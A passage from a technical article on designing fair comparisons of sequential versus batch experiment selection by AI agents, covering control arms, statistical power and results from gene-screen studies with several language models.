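The agent's choices depend on the record and not directly on the unknown θ, so the factors π are the same for every hypothesis and cancel. The same record leads to the same posterior whether the agent planned the experiments in advance or chose them one at a time. For example, if every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, a catalyst that fails its only run gets an estimate of 1/3 instead of 0. The estimates are unbiased when averaged over true success rates drawn from that prior, although they can still be biased for a particular true rate.

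This argument requires the correct prior and noise model, which an evaluator knows in a simulated world. The analysis must also include every result, because the posterior can be wrong if the agent leaves out runs it considers failures. Finally, the agent must have no other source of information about θ. If it recognizes the task from its training data, its choices are themselves evidence about θ, and the factors no longer cancel.

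### A penalty that grows with the number of features

Adapting can also make it harder to guarantee an answer. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, study an investigator who must find the best of K options with a probability of error of at most δ. Each option's expected reward is a linear function of d features. After n runs, the bounds on the error of an estimated reward are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and a small extra term:

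fixed sequence: w × √log(n²K/δ)

adaptive sequence: w × √(d × log(n/δ))

Here w depends on which options the investigator has tested. In a fixed sequence, the settings do not depend on the noise, so the errors tend to cancel. An adaptive policy chooses later settings in response to earlier noise, which can make the errors add up, and the bound must cover that case. With 16 features and logarithms of similar size, the adaptive bound is about four times as wide as the fixed-sequence bound. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the investigator may need about 16 times as many runs to claim the same confidence.

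The penalty depends on what the investigator wants to estimate. If one bound must cover all d unknowns, the bound for a fixed sequence already includes a factor of √d, and adapting adds only a factor of √log n. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) reports that this smaller penalty cannot be removed in general. For a single unknown, Lin and colleagues describe a worst-case policy that raises the squared error by a factor of order d log n, whatever estimation method the investigator uses. If only k of the d settings respond to earlier results and the others vary independently at random, the factor falls to about k log n. In a medical trial, for example, the choice of treatment may depend on only a few of the many characteristics recorded for each patient.

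Choosing in stages can avoid much of the penalty. *Fully adaptive algorithm for pure exploration in linear bandits* (2017) describes an earlier method by Soare and colleagues that uses a different static allocation in each phase. Within a phase, the settings do not depend on the noise, so the narrower bound applies. But Azizi and colleagues note that the method must discard data from previous phases to use this bound, which makes it perform worse in practice.

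If the analysis is at fault, the sequential arm's estimates will be biased or its agent will take longer to reach the required confidence, even when its experiments were as informative as the batch arm's. An evaluator can check this in a simulated world by computing the correct posterior from each arm's existing data. If the sequential arm's deficit disappears, the agent chose its experiments well and the original analysis caused the loss.

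## How is the comparison set up fairly for an AI agent?

Even if the sequential and batch arms use the same worlds and the same number of experiments, a difference in score can have causes other than feedback. The sequential agent may have had more chances to think, or the batch agent may have written a bad list of experiments. Additional arms and computed designs help rule out these explanations.

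### The arms and what each one removes

| Arm | Who chooses the experiments, and when | What the arm removes |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The agent, after each true result | Nothing |
| Batch | The agent, in one list before any result | Any influence of results on the choice |
| Withheld feedback | The agent, one at a time, with a neutral message instead of each result | The results, but not the separate turns |
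| Permuted feedback | The agent, after seeing shuffled outcomes | The link between an experiment and its outcome |
| Replayed plan | The agent, during its sequential run in a different world | The link between the experiments and this world |
| Random | A program, by chance | Deliberate choice |
| Computed batch plan | An algorithm, before any result | The agent and the use of results |
| Computed adaptive policy | An algorithm, after each result | The agent |

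The sequential, batch and withheld-feedback arms, together with the two computed designs, are enough to answer the main questions. The other arms mainly help explain any surprising results.

A perfect planner would score the same with feedback withheld as in the batch arm, because results cannot influence its choices in either. A real agent may score lower with feedback withheld, because it adds experiments one at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. It may therefore plan as short-sightedly as the greedy investigator who put the first cut at 1/2.

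McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use a suitable neutral message in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let language models answer hard benchmark questions repeatedly, and in one condition the model receives the message "Your answer has been saved" after every attempt, right or wrong.

Permuted feedback shuffles outcomes among candidates, so the agent still receives results, but they no longer show which candidates worked. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) uses it with agents that search for genes or molecules with a desired effect. The study pairs each candidate with another candidate's outcome, which leaves the overall distribution of outcomes unchanged. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) shuffles "hit" and "miss" labels within each round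 of 100 genes, so the agent still sees the true number of hits per round. It also includes an arm that withholds feedback.

An agent that runs one experiment at a time has no round of results to shuffle. The evaluator can instead show it the outcome from the same step of a run in another world. But the swap must not be obvious. In a chemical simulation, measurements that start at the wrong concentration would reveal the swap immediately.

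Shuffled results can also mislead an agent, so the shuffled arm may score lower than the withheld-feedback arm. The difference between those two scores measures the harm done by false results. The sequential arm's lead over the withheld-feedback arm is therefore a better estimate of what true results add than its lead over the shuffled arm.

An agent might also react to the order of the records in its history. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing two changes to that history. One swaps scores between actions, and the other reorders the actions but keeps each one with its score. If only the swap changes the agent's decisions, the agent is responding to which action earned which score.

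The replayed plan adapts an idea from animal experiments. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes how researchers tied one animal's outcomes to another's actions, and applies the design to two copies of a language model. In an experiment-selection test, world 2 can receive the list of experiments that the agent ran in world 1, world 3 the list from world 2, and so on. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses the same kind of shift for messages that agents would normally receive back from themselves. The shift does not change how often each message appears at each step.

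If the sequential arm beats the replayed plan, the agent's experiments suited the particular world and were not just good in general. However, the replayed plan is a poor substitute for a batch arm, because using it alone would overstate the value of adapting. For example, when an agent finds an object in a row of 16 positions by halving, its four questions always cut the row into pieces of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 positions. When replayed in a new world where the object is equally likely to be anywhere, these questions yield 1.88 bits on average, while the best batch plan yields 2.31 bits.

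The computed designs show what is attainable. After each experiment, the adaptive reference of Kuroki and colleagues fits all 20 reaction mechanisms to the data, simulates possible next experiments with the fitted rate constants, and runs the one with the highest estimated information gain. The language models have no such simulator. The reference is still not an upper bound on performance, because it ignores uncertainty about the rate constants and looks only one step ahead. A matching batch reference could apply a similar calculation to whole lists of five experiments.

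The batch reference should be as strong as the adaptive one. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), an investigator repeatedly queries several language models to classify something. Under the static design, the investigator may choose both the total number of queries and how to divide them among the models. A static design that divided the queries equally would be easier to beat.

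### What has to be the same in every arm

The arms should use the same worlds, with noise that depends only on the world, the settings and the repeat number. An agent that runs the same reaction in two arms then gets the same reading, even if it runs the reaction at different times. A second run at the same settings within an arm needs new noise. In the simulated market of Lu and colleagues, repeating an experiment used up budget but returned the same summary. That rule would make repeats worthless in a study of noisy measurements.

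Agents in both arms should run the same number of experiments, not just have the same limit. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of language models solve puzzles by exchanging private information. In one task that allowed 16 turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average. If agents in the sequential arm also stop early, they collect less data than batch agents that listed the full number of experiments in advance. The simplest rule is to require agents in both arms to run every experiment they are allowed.

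Invalid requests should also be handled the same way in the adaptive and batch conditions. In the study by Wainrib and colleagues, when a model proposed genes that were not in the library, a program replaced them with random ones. These random picks made up 39–50% of the tests with an older model. With random replacement, an agent that makes more invalid requests as its record grows would appear to use results badly. It is better to return an error and let the agent correct the request without losing an experiment.

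The sequential and batch agents should both have all their data, in the same format, when they answer. In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), agents diagnose simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, in up to 15 experiments. An agent can access results from earlier turns only through its own notes or by running code on the stored data, so the task tests record-keeping as well as choice of experiments. To test choice alone, the evaluator can show the full record at every turn and give both agents the complete table before they answer. If the sequential agent can run code or simulate hypotheses between experiments, the batch agent needs the same tools while it plans.

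Small differences in wording can also matter, so if one arm has a counter of remaining experiments, the other should have one too. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) compares messages about an agent's remaining tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) with a neutral message about a log entry. This separates the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of receiving an extra message.

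An evaluator should describe the task identically in both arms and avoid urging only the batch agent to commit, because matching the length of two messages does not make them equivalent. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) compares an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy with filler text of the same length, but notes that the instruction also changes the vocabulary, tone and framing.

The amount of reasoning is harder to equalize. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matches the number of reasoning tokens requested, because counts of the tokens actually used are unreliable. By one count, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 1,270 tokens when allowed 10,000. An evaluator can set equal limits and also report the observed counts. *PACE* (2026) points out that equal tokens do not guarantee equal cost or waiting time, so cost and waiting time are also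 worth recording.

### Giving the batch agent as much time to think

The easiest way to build a batch arm is to ask the model for the whole plan in one call, but this reduces the agent's thinking time as well as removing feedback. McFadyen and colleagues allow 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. At that limit, an agent choosing five experiments in five calls could use 80,000 tokens, while one planning all five in a single call could use only 16,000.

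The problem appears in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), where agents answer questions about digital models of buildings. The adaptive agent explores a model step by step, while the static one writes code in a single pass. The adaptive agent's lead of about 37 points therefore combines the value of feedback and extra turns.

The remedy is to give the batch agent the same number of turns and let it revise its plan. For five experiments, the schedule could be:

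| Turn | Sequential arm | Batch arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose experiment 1 | Draft all five experiments |
| 2–5 | See a result, then choose the next experiment | See a neutral message, then revise the draft |
| 6–7 | See all the results, then analyse them | See all the results, then analyse them |

The batch arm's experiments don't run until turn 5 is over. Each turn has the same reasoning limit in both arms, so the batch agent can use as many tokens to plan its experiments as the sequential agent uses to choose its experiments.

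The study by McFadyen and colleagues is a good template for the messages between turns. Models told whether their answer was correct and models given only the neutral message receive the same continuation prompt, an instruction to consider whether their approach is promising, then refine the answer or try something different. An experiment-selection test could also use one prompt in all arms and vary only the content of the record. The prompt could be: "Here is the current record. Reconsider how to use the remaining experiments, then continue."

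McFadyen and colleagues end a run at the first correct answer if the model receives feedback, but let the run continue if the model receives none. That rule suits a study of repeated attempts, but a test of experiment selection should not use it because the test needs a fixed number of turns.

Matching the number of turns also avoids a bias against the sequential arm. A language model may perform worse in a long conversation than when it gets the same task all at once. *TurnWise* (2026) measures this by comparing a model's responses in conversations with its responses to equivalent single prompts. If only the sequential arm had several turns, this weakness could hide a benefit of feedback.

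Eisenstein and colleagues vary the number of turns while keeping the total length of the messages fixed. In principle, extra turns cannot hurt, because players can spread the same messages over more turns. Similarly, the best adaptive policy is at least as good as the best batch plan. Real agents, however, may still do worse with more turns or when they choose experiments adaptively. Eisenstein and colleagues also divide the length equally among turns. This would be a poor rule for reasoning tokens, because a batch agent may need one long calculation to coordinate its experiments. A total shared across turns is better than a small limit on each turn.

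To measure the effect of extra planning, the evaluator can run the batch arm with one planning turn and with five. Feedback does not contribute to the difference between the two scores.

### Crossing the data with the analysis

The schedule still leaves one inequality. By turn 6, the sequential agent has already thought about most of its results, while the batch agent is seeing all of its own for the first time. Their final answers may differ for this reason even if their data are equally informative.

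The evaluator can separate these effects by analysing each arm's data twice: once by the agent and once by a common solver. In a simulated world, the solver can compute the exact posterior and name the most probable hypothesis. Suppose an agent has four questions about the 16 positions, with these invented scores:

| Source of the data | Agent's answers | Common solver's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential arm | 60% | 70% |
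| Batch arm | 25% | 31% |

The solver's scores differ by 39 points, which is the effect of experiment selection alone. The agent loses 10 points by misreading the sequential data and 6 by misreading the batch data, so its own scores differ by only 35 points, which slightly understates the gain from its better choice of experiments.

The evaluator can also give the sequential record to a fresh copy of the agent that didn't help collect it. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) uses this kind of control with models that search for papers and then propose hypotheses. It gives each model the papers that its own agent retrieved, but without the search. The comparison splits the total gain from searching into the effect of the papers and the effect of the search process. With experiments, the fresh copy has the same data as the original agent, so any difference between their answers must come from having carried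 out the investigation.

### When a bad batch plan looks like a gain from adapting

To plan a good batch, an agent has to choose the experiments together, because the value of each depends on the others. With 100 possible settings, there are about 75 million sets of five. The sequential agent can consider 100 settings at a time and respond only to the results that occur.

An agent that cannot coordinate five experiment choices at once will do badly in the batch arm, and an evaluator could mistake the resulting gap between the adaptive and batch arms for skill at using results.

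A computed batch plan helps show whether an agent's low batch score comes from its choice of questions or its reading of the data. In the example above, the solver scored 31% using the agent's batch data, the highest score possible with four questions fixed in advance. The agent's plan was therefore good, and it scored only 25% because it misread the data. If the solver had also scored 25%, the plan would have been at fault. For example, an agent that asks the same question twice has only three different cuts, so it can name only four of the 16 positions, or 25%.

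In both cases, the agent's sequential score is 35 points higher than its batch score. The sequential score is 29 points above the computed batch plan's score, and the batch score is 6 points below the plan's. Only the 29 points measure how much better the agent did than any fixed list could.

### The share of the attainable gain

The agent's 35-point difference can be expressed as a share of the attainable gain:

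share = (agent's sequential score − agent's batch score) / (adaptive reference − batch reference)

The attainable scores in this world are 100% and 31%, so the agent's share is

(60 − 25) / (100 − 31) = 35/69 = 0.51

or about half.

Chen and colleagues score repairs in a similar way. They divide the improvement from the agent's repair by the improvement from the best repair that a computer search finds, so doing nothing scores 0 and matching the search scores 1. They also score harmful repairs as 0. The share of the attainable gain should instead be allowed to fall below 0, because a negative value shows that the agent did worse when it could respond to results.

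A lower batch score raises the agent's share. If the agent had scored 31% in the batch arm instead of 25%, its share would have fallen from 51% to 42%, even though it had improved. An agent that scored 80% in the adaptive arm and 11% in the batch arm would have a share of 100% without matching the reference in either. Using the computed plan's batch score instead of the agent's avoids this problem and gives the original agent a share of 29/69, or 42%.

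The ratio is also unreliable when the attainable gain is small. If the attainable gain is 2 points and the agent's measured gain could be off by 7, the ratio could be off by 350 percentage points. To combine several worlds, the evaluator should divide the sum of the agent's gains by the sum of the attainable gains, because an average of separate ratios could depend almost entirely on a few worlds with tiny attainable gains.

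A share above 100% can mean that the adaptive reference was too low, or that the agent had information about the world that the algorithm lacked. A report should therefore give all four scores along with the share.

### How many worlds the comparison needs

Suppose the true success rates are 55% in the sequential arm and 45% in the batch arm, and each arm uses different worlds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of worlds per arm must be about

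n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10² ≈ 390

That makes 780 runs. A difference of 5 points would need about four times as many.

Running both arms in the same worlds can reduce the number considerably. In *UserSWE* (2026), every coding agent gets the same 72 tasks, so differences in task difficulty drop out of the comparison. With paired worlds, the only informative ones are those in which one arm succeeds and the other fails. If these make up a proportion q of all worlds, the evaluator needs about

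n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − 0.10²) / 0.10²

| Worlds in which only one arm succeeds | Paired worlds needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 390 |
| 30% | 230 |
| 20% | 150 |

When the two arms' results are unrelated, q is about 50% and pairing saves no runs. When q is 20%, the evaluator needs 300 runs instead of 780. The evaluator can estimate q with a small pilot study, and using the same noise in both arms should help reduce q.

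Chen and colleagues analyse paired runs with an exact McNemar test, which tests whether the two arms are equally likely to be the only one to succeed in a world. If, out of 150 worlds, only the sequential arm succeeds in 22 and only the batch arm succeeds in 8, the p-value is 0.016.

A language model can behave differently each time it runs, but repeated runs in one world do not count as new worlds. Wainrib and colleagues average ten runs for each of ten biological features, then compare the ten averages. If the true gain varies as much between worlds as the measured gain varies between runs in one world, running 400 worlds once each gives an estimate with 40% of the variance from running 100 worlds four times each, using the same number of runs.

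A comparison across a small number of worlds can be inconclusive even when the average effect is large. In the 24 worlds of Lu and colleagues, access to experiments reduced the average loss by more than half, but an exact test that treated each world as one observation gave a two-sided p-value of 0.075.

With eight arms, there are 28 possible pairs to compare, and one could easily look significant by chance, so the evaluator should name the main comparison before the test. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* follows this practice, treating one comparison as confirmatory and the rest as secondary. Detecting a difference between two agents' adaptivity gains typically takes about twice as many worlds as detecting a gain of the same size in one agent.

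### Explaining a difference near zero

The evaluator should check how precise a small difference is before explaining it. With 150 paired worlds, 20% of them informative, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a measured difference of 1 point could be consistent with a true gain of 8.

If the estimate is precise, the computed references show whether the agent could have gained anything. If it could have but didn't, prior knowledge may have made the results unnecessary. An arm with no experiments tests whether the agent can already guess the answer. Chen and colleagues make such knowledge less useful by randomly assigning causal roles to the controls in their production systems, while still giving them realistic names.

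An agent that ignores its results can look much like one that understands them but cannot design a useful experiment. To tell these apart, the evaluator can pause the run after each result and ask a copy of the agent how probable each hypothesis is. Using a copy keeps the question from influencing the run. If the probabilities are far from the correct posterior, the agent has failed to update its beliefs. If they are close, a program can use them to choose the next experiment. A higher score with the program's choices shows that the agent failed to turn its beliefs into useful experiments. Kuroki and colleagues similarly score belief updates and experiment design separately in the agents' written reasoning.

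An evaluator can also test directly whether a result changes the agent's next choice by giving it two versions of the record with different outcomes and comparing its responses. Because a model may respond differently even to identical records, Xu and colleagues call it twice with each version and subtract the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them. If choices differ 50% of the time between versions and 20% within them, the changed outcome accounts for 30 percentage points.

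| Explanation for a difference near zero | Control that can identify it | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No attainable gain | Computed batch and adaptive designs | Both designs score about the same |
| Strong prior knowledge | No experiments; worlds with randomly assigned causal roles | The agent scores well without data, and its score falls when the roles are random |
| Failure to update beliefs | Stated probabilities compared with the correct posterior | The probabilities hardly change, or change in the wrong direction |
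| Failure to turn beliefs into experiments | A program that chooses experiments from the agent's stated beliefs | The beliefs are accurate, and the program's choices raise the score |
| Ceiling effect | Fewer experiments or more noise in both arms | Both arms scored near the maximum, and a difference appears when the task is harder |
| Errors in the final analysis | A common solver for both arms' data | The solver finds a difference that the agent's answers hide |

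## Do language-model agents use the results they are shown?

Language models learn a great deal of biology in training, so an agent searching for genes with a certain effect can score well while ignoring its experimental results. Several research groups have tried to separate the contribution of prior knowledge from that of the results. They use recorded data from laboratories that have already altered thousands of genes one at a time and measured what happened. The agent picks genes in rounds, and the evaluator looks up the recorded outcomes. Genes whose effect passes a set threshold count as hits.

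In these gene searches, every agent chooses its experiments in rounds rather than all in advance. The controls keep the rounds but shuffle the outcomes among the genes or withhold them.

### Shuffled outcomes and models from 2024

Gupta and colleagues ran BioDiscoveryAgent, an existing program that gives a language model the full record of results so far and asks it for the next genes to test. The agent could test 128 genes in each of five rounds, for a total of 640 out of more than 18,000. Each of the five datasets records a different effect, such as a change in the production of interleukin-2 (IL2), a protein that immune cells use to signal.

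With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent found 59.4 hits on the IL2 dataset with real outcomes and 57.6 with shuffled ones, averaged over five runs. On the IFNG dataset, which concerns another immune signal, it found 78.8 and 79.4. The averages over all five datasets are just as close:

| Model | Hits with real outcomes | Hits with shuffled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
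| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Random selection finds 30.3 hits on average, so Qwen did no better than chance even when it was shown real outcomes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models do not use the results in their prompt to design experiments, and that their hits come from prior knowledge.

The test could have missed a small effect. If the standard deviation between runs is about 5 hits, the margin of error is about 6 hits for one dataset and 3 for the average of five. Claude could then have gained one or two hits from seeing real outcomes, but not ten.

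The outcomes did contain useful information. Gupta and colleagues also ran Linear UCB, a simple algorithm that predicts each gene's effect from its embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the gene. It then tests the genes whose predicted effects are high or uncertain. With Qwen's embeddings, it averaged 54.0 hits, nearly twice as many as Qwen found by choosing genes itself and about as many as Claude found. A method designed to learn from results can still fail if its assumptions about the pattern are wrong. A Gaussian process, which is more flexible than Linear UCB, found 147.8 hits on IL2 but fewer than random selection on the other four datasets.

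A hybrid method did better than either. The language model named five promising genes, and a program filled the round with the untested genes most similar to them. With Claude Sonnet 4, the best version averaged 90.7 hits, compared with 58.6 when the same model chose every gene itself with a similarity tool. When random genes replaced the model's five, the average fell to 48.1, so the model's suggestions mattered. These results do not show whether those suggestions depended on earlier outcomes, because the model received real outcomes in both methods.

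All three models in the shuffling test date from 2024, and two of them are small. The results are good evidence that these models ignored their feedback in this task, but weak evidence about language models in general.

### A newer model that gained from real outcomes

Wainrib and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and different data. Their dataset comes from images of stained cells, each with one of about 8,000 genes switched off. The agent looks for genes that change one image measurement, such as the brightness of a stain in the cell nucleus. It can test 100 genes in each of ten rounds, or about one-eighth of the total. The table gives the average number of hits across ten image measurements, with ten runs for each.

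| Information for the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled outcomes | – | 18.4 |
| Real outcomes | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| Real outcomes and a hypothesis register | – | 31.4 |

Random selection found 11.0 hits. Showing Sonnet 4.6 real outcomes raised its number of hits by 44% (p = 0.003). With Sonnet 4.5, the gain was not significant. Wainrib and colleagues report this gain as 0.8 hits in their abstract, but the averages differ by 1.7.

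The agent in the last row keeps a written list of hypotheses and updates its confidence in each one. Its prompt also shows how recently tested genes changed other image measurements. The extra 2.1 hits may therefore come from the hypothesis list, the additional data or both. About half of the improvement comes from a single image measurement, for which the average rose from 37.5 to 48.3 hits.

Even without the register, the software around the model did part of the analysis. It took the first letters of each successful gene's name, up to four, and added the five most common prefixes to the prompt. Prefixes are useful because related genes often have similar names. POLR2A and POLR3B, for example, both encode parts of enzymes that copy DNA into RNA. The prompt also included an instruction to look for genes with names similar to those of the successful genes. A model could follow this instruction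 by matching letters, without knowing any biology.

The agent without outcomes received neither the prefix counts nor the instruction to follow up successful genes. The gain of 8.9 hits therefore measures the combined effect of the outcomes and this extra help. The shuffled version kept the instructions and still did badly, so the help was of little use without real outcomes. The register agent gained without prefix counts in its prompt, but its software performed a different analysis, counting which other image measurements the successful genes tended to change. It is unclear how much Sonnet 4.6 would gain from a bare list of outcomes.

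In one run that Wainrib and colleagues describe in detail, the agent benefited from its results by testing genes related to earlier hits. Its first-round hits included TAF1 and POLR2A, and in the second round it tested more members of both families and found TAF5 and POLR3B. The success rate of this strategy can be calculated from the study's counts for each gene family. The agent tested 173 genes from families that had produced a hit in an earlier round, and nine of them (5.2%) were hits. The hit rate was 3.1% for its other 827 tests and 1.9% for genes chosen at random.

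The benefit depends on how the hits are distributed. Showing the agent real outcomes raised the average from 17.0 to 43.1 hits for one image measurement, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 for another. Wainrib and colleagues attribute the large gains to families in which one hit makes others more likely.

### Invalid requests can hide learning

When a model requested a gene outside the library, a random gene replaced it. This affected Sonnet 4.5 much more than Sonnet 4.6. Most of the invalid names belonged to real genes from promising families, so the model often had a sensible idea that it could not test. Sonnet 4.5 made no invalid requests in the first round, but by the sixth they made up about 60% of its choices.

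Showing the outcomes raised the share of invalid names from 33% to 45% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 3% to 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The random replacements for these names therefore reduced the benefit of feedback more for Sonnet 4.5.

A rough calculation removes their effect. Random genes produce about 1.1 hits per 100 tests. If the share of random tests equals the share of invalid names, Sonnet 4.5 with real outcomes made about 547 valid choices and found 16.8 of its 21.8 hits with them. The same calculation for all four conditions gives these hit rates among valid choices:

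| Model | No outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1% | 3.1% |

With real outcomes, the valid choices of the older model, Sonnet 4.5, succeeded as often as the newer model's. This may overstate Sonnet 4.5's ability, because it made fewer valid choices and those may have been mainly its best ones. Still, its small overall gain doesn't show that it ignored the results, since it may have learned from them and then chosen unavailable genes.

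Wainrib and colleagues caution that the newer model probably also differs in biological knowledge, reasoning and ability to use long prompts.

### False outcomes and missing outcomes

Shuffled outcomes can mislead an agent by giving it false reasons to abandon what it already knows.

Suppose a round of 100 genes contains three hits. Shuffling assigns the hit labels to three random genes, and the average number of real hits among them is 0.09, so nearly every real hit looks like a failure. An agent that trusts the shuffled results will drop the gene families that worked and spend its next round on relatives of genes that did nothing.

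The loss from shuffled outcomes depends on how well the agent would have chosen without outcomes. Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 hits per 1,000 tests without outcomes, and random selection found 11.0. If false leads are no better than random genes, the agent loses about 0.9 hits for every 100 tests it runs on them. The average loss of 2.0 hits would then correspond to about 210 misdirected tests out of 1,000.

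The difference of 10.9 hits between real and shuffled outcomes combines a benefit of 8.9 from real outcomes with a loss of 2.0 from shuffled ones. That average loss is not significant (p = 0.15), but the harm was clearer for some image measurements. Shuffled outcomes reduced hits from 19.7 to 13.5 in one case and from 12.8 to 7.6 in another (p = 0.008 for each).

Gupta and colleagues found that their agents scored nearly the same with real outcomes as with shuffled ones. If the agents had acted on the outcomes, real ones should have helped and shuffled ones should have hurt, and both effects would have widened the gap between the scores. On the IL2 dataset, the Gaussian process used the outcomes to find more than twice as many hits as Claude. One gene's outcome therefore did help predict others, so uninformative outcomes are unlikely to explain the nearly equal scores.

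### Withholding outcomes from five models

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, tested a wider range of models and used a control that hid the outcomes from the agents. Their benchmark contains 1,389 screens, experiments in which researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the activity of many genes one at a time. They tested the agents on 20 screens that each cover nearly the whole genome. An agent saw a description of the experiment and chose 100 genes to test in each of ten rounds. In the control, it also saw which genes it had already tested, but not which were hits.

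The score is the enrichment factor, the number of hits divided by the number expected from random selection. A score of 4 means four times as many hits as expected by chance.

| Model | Without outcomes | With outcomes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.38 | 4.71 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.65 | 4.00 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.55 | 3.86 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.32 | 2.65 | 14% |

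All five models did better when shown outcomes, which agrees with Wainrib and colleagues' finding that language models can learn from outcomes. But the models all searched the same 20 screens, so their results are not independent. The gains were also small compared with what the models achieved without outcomes. After testing about 5% of the genes, Gemini 3.1 Pro had found 22.9% of all hits without outcomes and 24.6% with them.

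Like Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 wasted more tests when they saw outcomes. With outcomes, 54% of Kimi's choices yielded no usable measurement, compared with 37% without them. For Opus, the shares were 35% and 29%. The enrichment factor counts invalid names and empty slots as misses. If we count only measured genes, outcomes raised Kimi's hit rate by about 50% instead of 10%. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for Sonnet 4.5, because a model that names fewer valid genes may be naming only its best candidates.

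### Ability, task and prompt

More capable models probably use results better. The models from 2024 gained nothing, and Sonnet 4.6 gained much more than Sonnet 4.5 in the same task with the same prompt. But capability cannot explain the whole pattern. Claude Opus 4.8, released after Sonnet 4.6, gained only 9% in Edwards et al., while Sonnet 4.6 gained 44% in Wainrib et al.

One difference between those studies is how much the models could achieve with prior knowledge alone. Without outcomes, Sonnet 4.6 found 1.9 times as many hits as random selection, while the five models in the later study found 2.3 to 4.4 times as many. It is hard to predict from the biological literature which genes change the brightness of a stain, whereas Edwards and colleagues selected screens for which a language model could predict at least some hits from the description. An agent that already knows many of the best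 candidates has less to learn from its first rounds.

Prior knowledge can't be the only reason, because Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest score without outcomes and still gained only 14%. The image data may also have been especially easy to learn from, because the hits clustered in families and the agent received recorded outcomes with no new noise added.

The prompts also differed. Wainrib and colleagues told the model to follow up successful genes and gave it clues for how to do so. Edwards and colleagues told the model to "use only your knowledge of biology" and to return a list of genes without any reasoning. The instruction to use only knowledge of biology appears even in prompts that include outcomes, and a model could reasonably interpret it as advice not to rely on them. The small gains may therefore understate what these models can do.

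An evaluator could separate these explanations by running one model on both datasets with both prompts, each time with and without outcomes. If seeing outcomes helped more on the image data whichever prompt was used, task structure would be the more likely cause. If the gain depended on the prompt instead, the earlier studies would have measured how well the instructions drew out an ability as much as the ability itself.

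### Rewarding an agent for using results

Edwards and colleagues also trained a policy specifically to respond to outcomes. AssayFormer is a small neural network that gives every untested gene a score based on the description of the screen and the outcomes so far. After initial training on 1,349 older screens, it practised complete searches on them. Its reward in each round was:

reward = hits in AssayFormer's batch − hits in a batch chosen without outcomes

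A frozen copy of the network chose the second batch from the same untested genes, without access to any outcomes. AssayFormer therefore received no extra reward for hits that the copy could find equally well from general patterns. Trained with this reward, it reached an enrichment factor of 4.83, compared with 4.29 for a version rewarded only for its final score.

One test screen was for genes that regulate a signalling pathway involved in inflammation. After three rounds, AssayFormer had been shown results for 300 genes, 24 of which were hits. It then chose a batch with 11 hits. When it chose from the same point with the outcomes hidden, its batch had only seven.

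In the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses its prior knowledge to choose the first three batches, and the trained policy, AssayFormer, chooses the other seven. This raises the enrichment factor to 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for AssayFormer alone. Gemini's later choices therefore missed many reachable hits when it worked alone.

AssayFormer's improvement over Gemini is 0.96, nearly three times what Gemini gained from seeing outcomes. Not all of it comes from better use of the current results, because AssayFormer also learned from older screens which genes are often hits together, and Gemini had no direct access to those data. The comparison therefore shows how much room there was for improvement, but not how much of it an agent could achieve by making better use of the same prompt.

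Edwards and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, first on searches by GLM-5.1 and then on its own searches. Its enrichment factor rose from 2.65 to 3.69. The training rewarded finding hits and returning usable lists, without comparing the model to a version that saw no outcomes, so the model may have improved its use of results, its initial guesses or its ability to follow the format.

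### Consulting a model once or after every round

An agent can also use results to revise the procedure that chooses its experiments. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) studied this with Claude Opus 5. The task is to predict how well variants of a protein work, where each variant differs from the original by one amino acid. A search starts with 96 measured variants and adds 96 more in each of six rounds. Zeng and Luo replayed such searches on 36 recorded datasets.

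Claude adjusts up to 15 settings of a smaller statistical model, the predictor, rather than selecting individual variants itself. These settings determine how the predictor cleans its data, which features it uses, how it trains and which rule it uses to select the next 96 variants. The rule may select variants at random, take those with the highest predicted values, or spread the measurements over different kinds of variant. Changes to the selection rule always take effect, but other changes remain only if they improve the predictor's performance on measured variants left out of its training.

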